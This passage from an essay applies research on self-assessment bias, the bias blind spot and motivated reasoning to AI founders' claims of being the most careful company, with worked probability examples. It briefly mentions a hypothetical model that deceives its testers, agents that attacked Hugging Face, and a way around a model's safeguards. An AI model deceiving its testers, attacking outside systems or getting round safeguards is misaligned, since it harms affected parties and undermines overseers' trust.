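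The studies' results also differed far more than chance would explain. The estimated true effect varied across studies with a standard deviation of about 0.54, so it must be close to zero in some settings. Nobody has measured the effect among people who run AI companies.

Most people seem to have believed their inflated self-ratings rather than just boasting, at least in the experiments that Zell and colleagues cite. In some, people bet money that they would outrank others. In others, paying people for accuracy did not remove the inflation.

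### Moral superiority

A founder's claim to be more careful than rivals is also a moral claim, because it implies that the rivals would put other people at risk for profit or power. Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay studied such claims in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017). They asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on traits related to morality, sociability and competence, then estimated how much of the gap between the two ratings was irrational.

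Some of the gap may be reasonable, for the same reason as in Moore and Healy's model. Someone with good evidence of her own honesty might rate herself 6 out of 7. She knows almost nothing about the average person's honesty, so she might cautiously guess nearer the middle of the scale, perhaps 5. She has then rated herself above average without reasoning badly. Tappin and McKay tried to separate this reasonable part of the gap from the rest. They found an irrational part in almost everyone's ratings of moral traits, and it was larger than for sociability or competence. It was unrelated to self-esteem, which doesn't fit well with the theory that people inflate their virtues to feel good about themselves. Tappin and McKay had ratings but no record of anyone's behaviour, so the size of the irrational part depends on their model of what a reasonable person would infer.

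In a 2014 study, Constantine Sedikides, one of Zell's co-authors, and three colleagues asked 79 inmates of an English prison, most of whom had committed violence or robbery, to compare themselves with the average prisoner and the average member of the public on nine virtues. The inmates rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine and above the public on eight, including honesty, kindness, generosity and trustworthiness. On the ninth, obeying the law, they rated themselves about equal to the public.

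The sample of 79 inmates was small, and some of them may well have been kinder than the average citizen. Obeying the law was the only virtue that all of them had a record of failing at. Because of that record, they did not claim to be more law-abiding than the average citizen, but they still did not admit to being less so.

Psychologists have also compared people's moral predictions with their later behaviour. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students at Cornell whether they would buy a daffodil at an upcoming charity sale, and how many of their fellow students would. Eighty-three per cent said they would buy one, and on average the students expected 56 per cent of their peers to do so. When the sale came, 43 per cent bought one. The students had overestimated their own buying by 40 percentage points and their peers' by 13.

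Amodei was predicting his company's moral behaviour when he said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and so was Pachocki when he said that OpenAI would hold back scaling as needed. The daffodil experiment suggests that founders' doubts about their rivals' promises may be more justified than their confidence in their own. But it is weak evidence about how companies will behave. The students had made no public promise to buy a flower, whereas employees, regulators and journalists will notice if a company breaks its promise. Companies also lose far more by keeping their promises than the students would have lost by buying a flower.

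### Defining safety by one's own strengths

In 1989, Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg suggested that people can rate themselves above their peers without being mistaken about their own conduct, because they define traits in different ways. Students placed themselves well above their peers on vague traits, such as being sensitive, but much closer to the middle on clear ones, such as being neat. Someone who cries at films can define sensitivity as feeling deeply, and someone who never does can define it as noticing what other people need. Each can truthfully claim to be more sensitive than most people, by their own definition. In further experiments, students rated themselves less favourably when the researchers gave them less freedom to choose the criteria.

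Similarly, a cautious driver may think that safe driving means keeping a long distance from the car in front, while a fast driver may think it means having quick reactions. Zell and colleagues list several later studies that also found a larger better-than-average effect for qualities that were abstract, vague or hard for other people to verify.

The term "AI safety" is at least as vague as "safe driving." OpenAI has long argued for releasing models gradually, so that society can adapt and problems show up while they are still small. Safe Superintelligence promised to release nothing before its single product. Anthropic has put much of its effort into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which some of its founders were already working on at OpenAI. Meta has defended publishing the weights of its models partly on the ground that outsiders can then inspect them and fix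 their faults. Anthropic considers protecting weights from theft a large part of safety. The same act, such as publishing weights, can therefore count as a precaution at one company and a failure at another.

Suppose a judge accurately marks three companies out of ten for interpretability, gradual release and openness. Each company specialises in a different one of these, scoring 8 on it and 5 on the other two. If safety is the plain average of the three marks, every company scores 6. If each company instead counts its own speciality for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, it gives itself 6.5 and each of its rivals 5.75. Each company then believes it is the safest, even though all three are using the correct marks.

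Such definitions need not be self-serving. Someone who thinks that nobody can make AI safe without understanding its insides will go into interpretability, and after some years will probably be good at it. In that case the belief led to the strength, and the companies' definitions differ because they disagree about a difficult question. If the definitions are self-serving, they should change when a company's strengths or interests do. OpenAI's change of mind about openness looks like an example, since it promised in 2015 to share its research and later kept the details of its best models secret, citing safety among other reasons. But in a January 2016 email that came out of Musk's dispute with the company, Sutskever told him that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. The change suited OpenAI's business, but at least one founder had expected it before that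 business existed.

A founder could try to guard against defining carefulness in their own favour by writing down the criteria before looking at how their company and its rivals score. Outside organisations that rank companies on safety apply the same criteria to all of them, but they also have to decide what safety means.

### How most people can be right

*Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) showed that a majority of people can rank themselves above the median even when everyone agrees on what safe driving is and reasons perfectly. The title of Svenson's paper is meant to sound absurd because it asks about all drivers, who can't all be less risky than one another.

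In their main example, a large population contains equal numbers of bad, middling and good drivers. Nobody knows at first which group they belong to. Over a certain period, a bad driver has a 47/80 chance of causing an accident, a middling driver 9/16 and a good driver 1/20. For 2,400 drivers, 800 of each kind, that works out as follows:

| Group | Drivers | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|---|
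| Bad | 800 | 470 | 330 |
| Middling | 800 | 450 | 350 |
| Good | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 2,400 | 960 | 1,440 |

Sixty per cent of the drivers have had no accident. Of those 1,440, 760 are good drivers, so anyone with a clean record should conclude that the chance of being in the best group is

760 / 1,440 ≈ 53 per cent

Each driver without an accident is therefore more likely than not to be in the top third of all drivers, and is right to think so. If Svenson had surveyed this population, 60 per cent would have ranked themselves above the median, and he would have had no grounds for calling them overconfident. The 960 drivers with an accident should put their own chance of being in the top third at 40 / 960, or about 4 per cent. Averaged over all drivers, the two estimates come to exactly one third, as they should.

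The example works because a few people learn something very discouraging about themselves, while the majority get mildly good news. Benoît and Dubra conclude that a survey finding that most people think themselves better than average can't show that they are overconfident. They don't conclude that people are free of overconfidence.

The answers to such surveys are also ambiguous. In their 2007 working paper, *Overconfidence?*, Benoît and Dubra describe a woman who is unsure of her reaction time and has to say which tenth of the population she belongs to. She could honestly choose the sixth, the seventh or the eighth, depending on whether she goes by her average guess, the middle of her range of guesses or her most likely time. A founder of one of five companies who says "we are the most careful" might likewise mean that this is almost certain, or only that the company has a 30 per cent chance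 of being the most careful and each rival has less.

### Tests of whether people go too far

In Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, the two economists and the psychologist Don Moore worked out how much self-regard a rational population can have. Suppose that a share x of the people in a group each believe they have at least a chance q of being in the top share y. If their beliefs are well founded, at least q × x of the group really are in the top y. There is only room there for y, so

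q × x ≤ y

Everyone in a rational group can believe that they have at least an even chance of being in the top half. But no more than 60 per cent can believe that they have at least an even chance of being in the top 30 per cent, because at least half of the people who believe this should be right, and only 30 per cent of the group can be.

By this test some of the drivers do look overconfident. The limit for the top 30 per cent is 60 per cent of drivers, and 82.5 per cent of Svenson's Americans placed themselves there. On Svenson's scale, about 71 per cent of Koppel's drivers did so for safety and about 61 per cent for skill, which is barely over the limit. This assumes that people who tick a box for the top 30 per cent think they have at least an even chance of belonging there, which Benoît and colleagues consider plausible but not certain. The excess is clearer for safety, which is closer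 than skill to what AI founders claim.

Benoît and colleagues then ran two experiments designed to remove the ambiguity. In one, 129 people who were about to take an easy test of maths and logic puzzles could try to win $10 either by betting that they would score in the top half of those who had taken the test, or by drawing a poker chip from a bag with a known chance of winning. When the bag offered a 50 per cent chance, 74 per cent bet on themselves, which is not evidence of overconfidence because everyone could rationally have done so. When the bag's chance rose to 60 per cent, 64 per cent still bet on themselves, below the limit of 83 per cent for a rational group. When the choice was between betting on a score in the top 30 per cent and drawing from a bag with a 50 per cent chance, 52 per cent bet on themselves, again below the rational limit, which was 60 per cent.

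The group had passed every test of people's beliefs, but it failed when Benoît and colleagues checked their scores. At least half of the people who bet on reaching the top 30 per cent should have got there, but only a third did. A rational group would do that badly less than 1 per cent of the time.

In the other experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half of an easy quiz, under rules that rewarded them for giving their true opinion. The average should have been 50 per cent, or at most 52 because of rounding, but it was 67 per cent. The excess came mainly from students who had done well but not perfectly on a five-question practice quiz. The 31 who got all five practice questions right gave themselves a 71 per cent chance on average, and 71 per cent of them did reach the top half. The 36 who got three or four right gave themselves almost the same chance, 68 or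 69 per cent, but only about four in ten succeeded. Founders of AI companies are also more likely to have decent evidence of their own carefulness than perfect evidence.

Benoît and colleagues acknowledge that both experiments have a weakness because people may like betting on themselves. In the second experiment, a student who overstated the chance of success by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, found some support for this worry. He reran a 2005 experiment by Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini, in which groups voted on whether a knowledge test or a lottery should decide who got a bonus. In the original, most people preferred the lottery when the test was hard and the money was real. In Protte's online version, nearly three quarters preferred the test, whichever of two lotteries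 he offered instead. Their expected scores and the sample questions influenced their votes, but some who voted for the test said they wanted control over the outcome. Like the people who were eager to roll their own die, they may have wanted control without expecting to do better, and the same could be true of a founder.

Other researchers have run tests that meet Benoît and Dubra's standard, with mixed results. In *True overconfidence*, Merkle and Weber (2011) asked people to estimate how likely they were to fall at each point in the population, so the meaning of each answer was clear. In several kinds of task, people rated themselves considerably higher than rational updating could explain. Burks and colleagues (2013) also found overplacement, but Clark and Friesen (2008) did not, and neither did Moore and Healy across their easy and hard quizzes combined.

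Many chess players overrate themselves despite having good information about their skill. Tournament players have public ratings, which chess organisations update continually from their results. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a study of 3,088 of them, in which about 60 per cent said their rating was lower than they deserved, four times as many as thought it too high. Players with average ratings expected to win six out of ten games against someone with the same rating, when they should have expected to win five. The researchers checked again a year later, in case some players had been improving faster than their ratings showed. At least 90 per cent of the overconfident players had still not reached the rating they thought they deserved.

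These experiments suggest that Benoît and Dubra's argument explains part of the better-than-average effect and that a real bias accounts for some of the rest. The bias is clearest on easy tasks, and it persists despite accurate feedback in at least one field. Nobody has tested for it in a field that is as difficult as AI safety and offers as little feedback.

### Clean records among the companies

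No frontier AI company has yet caused a catastrophe, and each founder could take this as evidence that their company is careful. This may be a rational defence if founders are like the accident-free drivers in Benoît and Dubra's example, but the companies lack the two things that made a clean record informative there.

One is that accidents were common. A good driver was more than twice as likely as a bad one to have a clean record (95 per cent against 41 per cent). Catastrophes are rare, at least so far, so a clean record means little, as with the shuttle's first 24 flights. Suppose that a careful AI company has a 1 per cent chance of causing one in its first several years and a careless company a 5 per cent chance, and that before looking at its record we think a company equally likely to be either. After a clean record, the chance that it is careful is

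0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent

It was 50 per cent before.

Forty per cent of the drivers had caused accidents, and the drivers with clean records were comparing themselves with a population that included those who had. Suppose instead that Svenson had asked the 1,440 accident-free drivers to rank themselves only against each other. Each would still have a 53 per cent chance of being a good driver, but so would everyone else in the group. With nothing else to go on, each should put the chance of being in the safer half at 50 per cent. The frontier companies are in the same position. A record free of catastrophe can't support one company's claim to be more careful than the others while their records are equally clean.

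Smaller incidents might show which companies are more careful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic's incidents had been milder. If that is right, it is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, but what the public knows about a company's incidents depends on how hard the company looks for them and how honestly it reports them. If a careful company has 10 incidents in a year and finds and publishes 8 of them, while a careless one has 20 and publishes 5, the careless company will look safer to anyone who goes by the published numbers.

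Founders also have private evidence, since they hear their own company's arguments and may have seen colleagues give up something valuable for safety. But earnest arguments about safety probably take place at all of these companies, including any careless ones, so hearing them gives a founder little reason to think their own company is better than the rest. A delay that cost the company money is stronger evidence, provided the founder knows that rivals would not have accepted it.

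Benoît and colleagues' rule about averages applies to founders as well as to students. Only one company in a group of five can be the most careful, so across many such groups, founders with well-founded beliefs should give their own company a 20 per cent chance on average. If each of five founders gave their own company a 60 per cent chance, the total would be 300 per cent. In a group this small, that could happen without bad reasoning if all five happened to receive encouraging private news at once, but it would be unusual. Nobody has asked the founders for such numbers. Their public statements suggest that the total would be well over 100 per cent, but they contain no probabilities, so they can't confirm this.

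## Why people miss the bias in themselves

If five founders each gave their own company a 60 per cent chance of being the most careful, their estimates would add up to 300 per cent, and any of them could see that somebody was probably mistaken. Yet each could stay confident by supposing that the other four were wrong. Psychologists call this tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people the bias blind spot.

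Pronin, Lin and Ross introduced the term in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for one's successes and blaming one's failures on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75, and they rated themselves lower on all eight biases. Each student also rated one of their parents, about as low as themselves. A founder may likewise see colleagues as less biased than average.

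Stanford students may really reason better than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank (5.05 against 5.85) and was statistically clear for only four of the eight biases. The students claimed no advantage in putting things off, fearing public speaking or underestimating how long a job will take, which are all hard to miss in oneself. A third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, found the blind spot mainly for biases that are hard to notice in oneself and those that reflect badly on a person. These were mostly the same biases, so the survey couldn't separate the two explanations.

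The basic finding has replicated well. In 2021, Gilad Feldman and several colleagues reran parts of the work in three preregistered experiments with 969 people. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation. But they also rated themselves somewhat better on noticeable failings, so the contrast between biases and noticeable failings was less clear than in the original.

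In a study by Pronin and colleagues, the second in their paper, reading about a bias led few people to see it in themselves. They asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and said how they thought the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 24 per cent of the 79 accepted that they had flattered themselves, while 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent said they had been too modest. Some of those who stood by their ratings were no doubt right, since Benoît and Dubra showed that most people in a group can have good reason to rank themselves above the middle.

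In the third study, pairs of students took a test of "social intelligence" and received made-up scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. Pronin and colleagues then described this self-protective tendency and asked how far each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test. People in those 15 pairs saw more influence on their partner (4.30 out of 7) than on themselves (3.57). Most of the gap came from the high scorers, who noticed their partner's reason to dismiss the test but not their own equal reason to like it. The study was tiny, and a second question about the same bias showed no reliable difference. Still, a company that comes top of a safety ranking is in the high scorer's position when its rivals complain about the method.

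### Judging oneself by intentions

People may miss their own biases partly because they rely heavily on introspection to find them, although bias tends to operate outside awareness, as Pronin argues in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007). Someone searches their thoughts, finds no wish to be unfair and concludes that they were fair. People also assume that they see things as they are, so they think anyone who sees things differently must be biased. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (2004), trace much of this blind spot to the fact that other people's judgements and priorities sometimes differ from our own.

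Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested the part about introspection in experiments. People gave more weight to thoughts than to behaviour when they assessed their own bias, but not when they assessed somebody else's. The blind spot remained even when Pronin and Kugler showed observers the thoughts of the person they were judging, so our inability to read other people's minds doesn't fully explain it. People also believed that they should rely on introspection to judge themselves but that their peers should not.

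Suppose that Larch and a rival each discover that a new model sometimes deceives its testers. Each company argues about it for a week, fixes what it can and releases the model. Larch's founder remembers the arguments, the sleepless nights and the engineer who nearly resigned, but she sees only that the rival released a model with a known fault within a week. The rival's founder sees Larch the same way, so each sincerely thinks the other is careless, although both companies did the same thing. Publishing the minutes of their meetings would show each founder the other's deliberations, but Pronin and Kugler's result suggests that this would help less than one would hope.

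When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, commenters on his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked whether safety staff should own shares in the company. An Anthropic employee replied that when they argued internally for steps that would cost the company money, they did not notice their shares affecting the decision at all. A commenter pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders should find the risk plausible, and named other pressures they thought were stronger, including their social circle and a secure, high-status job. They still felt justified in their own view of the shares, but accepted that readers had no reason to adopt it.

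That is very candid, and the employee may be right, but an employee whose judgement the shares had distorted would probably write the same thing. Carlsmith instead accepted that the conflict of interest was real, gave his reasons for taking the shares anyway, including donations and family, and said he might give them up later.

### Whether intelligence or training helps

AI founders are unusually clever, and many have read widely about bias. Neither seems to help people much in seeing their own bias. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested the bias blind spot on the classic errors of reasoning, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The blind spot was no smaller in people with higher cognitive ability, and if anything slightly larger. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

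The Skeptic's Dictionary notes, from the same research, that people who score higher on tests of reasoning are less prone to most of these errors. Some of them are therefore correct when they say that they are less biased than average. But they are wrong when they assume that this is true of every kind of bias, including bias about their own virtue, where intelligence may give them little advantage.

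The blind spot may also come partly from the way psychologists ask about it. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) found strong evidence of the effect across 18 biases and more than 1,000 people, and the explanation that did best was based on how conversation works. When a questionnaire begins "Psychologists have claimed that people show...", readers can politely accept the claim about people in general, but they have learned nothing about themselves in particular. If this is right, the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others is partly a result of the wording and is weaker evidence of a failure of self-knowledge. It is less clear whether the wording could explain why the students stood by their flattering ratings after Pronin and colleagues invited them to reconsider.

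Some kinds of teaching reduce the bias blind spot. In Pronin and Kugler's last experiment, people stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers after reading how much of judgement is unconscious and why introspection therefore fails. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reduced the blind spot with a training video and a computer game that gave players feedback on their own errors, and some of the improvement lasted at least two months. Seeing one's own mistakes, or learning that one can't detect a bias by introspection, seems to help more than learning that the bias exists.

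### Reasoning towards a conclusion one wants

The bias blind spot can keep people from noticing their own motivated reasoning, which the psychologist Ziva Kunda described in 1990. People who want to reach a conclusion can't simply choose to believe it, because they also want to feel that a reasonable observer would agree. So they search their memory and the evidence for support, and they hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence. They end up with a real argument, often made of true statements.

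Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and paid them for accurately predicting what a neutral judge would award. On average, the plaintiffs predicted about $14,500 more than the defendants, although both had read the same file. When students learned their roles only after reading it, the gap was less than half as large, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 28 per cent to 6 per cent. The distortion therefore came largely from how students read the evidence once they knew their side.

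A later experiment told students about this bias before they negotiated. Their predictions stayed as far apart as before, because they expected only the other side to be biased. Making each student list the weaknesses of their own case did bring the predictions closer together.

Founders and their staff read nearly all the evidence about AI after they have chosen a side. Babcock's students had held their roles for less than an hour and had only a few dollars at stake. But the students knew little about the law, and no experiment shows how the effect changes when people know a field as well as AI researchers know theirs.

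### Credit for good behaviour

Moral licensing is the idea that people feel freer to do something bad after doing something good. Unlike motivated reasoning, it supposedly changes what people allow themselves to do, not what they believe. In a 2009 study, Sonya Sachdeva and two colleagues asked people to write a short story about themselves using a list of words, and then to give to charity. People given flattering words donated $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for neutral words and $5.30 for unflattering ones.

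That study had only 46 participants, and when Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times in 2014 to reproduce results from it with larger samples, they found no effect. The following year they pooled 91 studies of licensing and got an effect of 0.31, but the published studies showed larger effects than the unpublished ones. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott then corrected the pooled figure for selective publication and got 0.18 with one method and slightly less than zero with another. A later analysis of more than 100 experiments by Amanda Rotella and colleagues also found a small effect overall, though a much larger one when somebody had watched the good deed. Licensing may exist in some settings, but critics can't rely on it to argue that Anthropic's safety research makes its leaders feel entitled to take risks.

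Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, also used the word "licence" in a better-known argument about Anthropic. In June 2026 he argued that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the American government. Days earlier, the government had learned of a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's two most capable models and ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic complied but objected. Thompson asked why a company that calls its own technology dangerous would fight a government that was treating that technology as dangerous. He found the company's actions quite understandable for a business, but thought the way it justified them was unusual.

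Thompson's argument doesn't depend on the weak experiments. In moral licensing, a person uses past good deeds to excuse something they might otherwise think wrong. Thompson describes a company that thinks the act is right because it believes that whatever strengthens the careful company makes the world safer. That is closer to motivated reasoning. The dispute with the government is a poor test of it, though. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. If so, a company with no illusions about itself would have objected too.

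### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh has written the fullest account of this reasoning from inside a frontier AI company. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that the company began from a sincere premise and that he is confident Amodei cares immensely about the world, but he objects to where the premise leads.

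If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead is altruistic, and compromises that keep it ahead become easier to justify. But the argument works only while the competitors can't be trusted, and every sign that one of them is careful weakens the case for Anthropic's speed. The company therefore acquires an incentive to think badly of its competitors.

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose Larch's staff believe that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if their main rival leads the field and 10 per cent if Larch does, and that Larch's racing to stay ahead adds 4 percentage points. Racing is then worthwhile, since the total of 14 per cent is less than 20. Now suppose the rival adopts much better tests, and its figure drops to 12 per cent. This is good news for the world, but 14 is more than 12, so Larch's staff should stop racing, and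 the work they were proud of has become harmful.

They can avoid that conclusion by doubting that the rival's tests are any good, by deciding that Larch is more careful than they had thought, or by deciding that racing adds less risk than they had thought. Each of these could be true, and someone who wants to keep racing needs to find only one of them convincing.

Zarkesh writes that people who have built their identity on altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. He says he felt this himself, and that it is a troubling position when "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". He did not appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left. The intelligent and well-meaning people around him there shared his biases, which made those biases hard to recognise.

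As evidence he points to Anthropic's changing strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to work on capabilities at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He adds that it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. He was disturbed by how strong a reason the company needed to make any decision that risked falling behind.

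He credited Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next model and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. He also thought it had influenced the industry for the better, but on balance he was no longer confident that the world was better off for its existence. He wanted its staff to judge rivals more generously, and cited OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, closely guarded measures of how well the models predict text, as an act of good faith. He objected that Amodei had given this step a single sentence in an essay, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), which summarises a report in Business Insider.

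### What supports the account, and what doesn't

Jacob Coxon, a second former employee, noticed something similar. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and he resigned in September 2026 with a post that spread around the world. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were racing on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) describes the post as a warning about unsafe development practices.

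Coxon was more cautious when he spoke to reporters. In Axios' *Scoop*, he says there is sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pushing ahead. But he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he worried about what pressure would do in future. His account is therefore evidence of the attitude Zarkesh describes, but not of any harm from it. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of marketing. He still owns shares in OpenAI, though he criticised that company too.

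Both men left Anthropic, so their agreement is limited evidence. Employees who weighed the same doubts and decided that Anthropic was right still work there, and few of them publish letters about it. People who leave also have reasons to believe that leaving was correct. Zarkesh says that hundreds of conversations since he left, with people at other labs, safety researchers and journalists, have strengthened his doubts. He sees this as learning, and it may be, but one would also expect it of someone who had exchanged one group of like-minded people for another.

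The account is also hard to refute, because Anthropic's criticism of OpenAI fits it and any praise can be explained as a response to evidence too strong to ignore. A few facts do count against a simple version. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei warned against blaming one company, when he could have called his rival reckless. The race to the top also gives Anthropic a reason to welcome and announce more careful behaviour by OpenAI, since an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the aim was to make AI companies compete on safety. Anthropic's incentives to criticise and to praise OpenAI conflict, and outsiders can't tell which is stronger.

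Distrust can also be deserved. IT之家 quotes Zarkesh as saying he understands the historical reasons for Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI. OpenAI gave another reason in October 2026, when it fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni tell the company's oversight bodies that they had acted within the norms of the time and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They were defending themselves, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. But anyone at Anthropic who became warier of OpenAI after reading their letter was right to respond to a rival's conduct.

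The same charge of motivated reasoning fits the other companies. OpenAI's staff have a motive to see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, because then they would not have to match its precautions. Outside critics have an interest as well. Just before Anthropic's sale of shares, the Center for AI Safety and others published a statement calling the company's work on self-improving AI reckless. People who have spent years warning that the companies are reckless may be slow to accept evidence of care, just as founders may be slow to accept evidence of harm. One commenter under Carlsmith's post made this point about AI pessimists, but added that it was still reasonable to hold people to a higher standard when they work for a company whose product might destroy the world. That seems right, but it is an argument about responsibility and gives no reason to think that the critics reason better.

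*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Anthropic declined to comment on Zarkesh's letter. The closest thing to a reply came a month earlier, in October, when Amodei answered the campaigner Nathan Calvin. Calvin had published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought inconsistent with its stated concern about safety, including a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". In his answer, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended Anthropic by appealing to a race to the top, which he thinks works best from the frontier. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for a Californian AI law. He conceded that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes.

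Amodei's list is a better answer than a statement of good intentions, because other people can check the items on it. It doesn't address Zarkesh's worry directly, since a company could make many sacrifices and still judge its rivals too harshly. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, came closer to confirming part of that worry. Writing in a personal capacity after Coxon's resignation, he said that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, though he did not say that the fear was exaggerated.

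Companies could make Zarkesh's account easier to test by writing down in advance what a competitor would have to do to earn their trust, and what they would then do differently. If a rival met those conditions, it would support his account if the company found new reasons for doubt, and count against it if the company slowed down. The list would serve the same purpose as the one Babcock's students made of the weaknesses in their own case, and the company would have to write it while it still expected the rival to fail.

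## How much a founder's belief counts as evidence

Critics who doubt that AI founders are as careful as they believe often cite the research on bias. Their argument is easier to judge in separate steps:

1. Most people believe they are more careful than others, whether or not they are.
2. AI founders have further reasons to believe it, such as money, status and the need to justify their work, and these affect careful and careless founders alike.
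3. A careless founder is therefore almost as likely as a careful one to believe that the company is careful.
4. A belief that careful and careless founders hold almost equally often is weak evidence of carefulness.

Most people rate themselves above others on qualities such as honesty and safe driving, although Benoît and Dubra showed that many of them may have good grounds, and people often rate themselves below others on hard tasks. Nobody has surveyed founders, so the claim that they also overrate their own carefulness is an inference. It is plausible because a founder who stopped believing in the company's carefulness might have to give up years of work, a fortune and many friends, whether the company's tests were good or bad.

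Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that outsiders learn little from a founder's belief, not that any founder is mistaken. Some arithmetic shows how little they learn.

### Weighing a belief against an action

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The loss of Challenger, for example, was nearly 900 times as probable on the engineers' estimate of the risk as on the managers'. To use the ratio, we turn the chance that the claim is true into odds and multiply:

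odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Larch, the imaginary fifth company, is careful by some agreed standard. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that 95 per cent of careful founders and 80 per cent of careless founders would believe their company was careful. The likelihood ratio of the belief is 95/80, or about 1.19. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 0.51, so learning that Larch's founder believes the company is careful raises the outsider's estimate only slightly, from 30 to about 34 per cent.

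Now suppose that Larch takes a step that loses it money, speed or freedom and that a careless company would be unlikely to take. If 40 per cent of careful companies and 5 per cent of careless ones would take that step, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the chance that Larch is careful rises from 30 per cent to about 77 per cent. The table also shows what the outsider should conclude if the founder doubts the company's carefulness, or if Larch doesn't take the step.

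| What the outsider learns | If careful | If careless | Likelihood ratio | Chance that Larch is careful (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder believes Larch is careful | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 34% |
| The founder doubts it | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Larch takes the costly action | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |
| Larch does not take it | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |

On these numbers, a founder's doubt would be much stronger evidence than a founder's confidence, because almost all founders are confident. Not taking the costly action is only weak evidence against Larch, since most careful companies don't take it either.

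Outsiders also can't observe a founder's belief, only statements about it. Founders have a reason to say their company is careful, because investors, recruits and regulators like to hear it. If 99 per cent of careful founders and 97 per cent of careless ones would say so, the statement raises the chance that a founder is careful from 30 per cent to 30.4 per cent. Repeating the claim adds nothing, and hearing it from employees adds little if they joined because they already agreed.

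Actions that involve a sacrifice need the same scrutiny. If Larch delayed a model when its chips were late anyway, perhaps 30 per cent of careless companies would have done the same. The ratio then falls from 8 to 1.3, and the delay raises the chance that Larch is careful only to 36 per cent. The strength of the evidence from a real step, such as Anthropic's training delay, therefore depends on how many careless companies would have taken it.

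### Weak evidence for a claim is not evidence against it

In the example, the founder's belief slightly raised the outsider's estimate that the company is careful, from 30 per cent to 34. A critic who takes a founder's confidence as a reason to think the company is probably careless is therefore mistaken, though the critic may have other reasons to think so. The research on bias doesn't justify the starting figure of 30 per cent, which has to be based on the company's incentives or its record.

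A belief can count against itself, but only if there is reason to think the faculty that produced it is anti-reliable. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish an anti-reliable faculty, which tends to give wrong answers, from an unreliable one, which doesn't track the truth well. A hiker should ignore a compass needle that spins at random, but if she knows the needle points south, she can find north by walking the other way.

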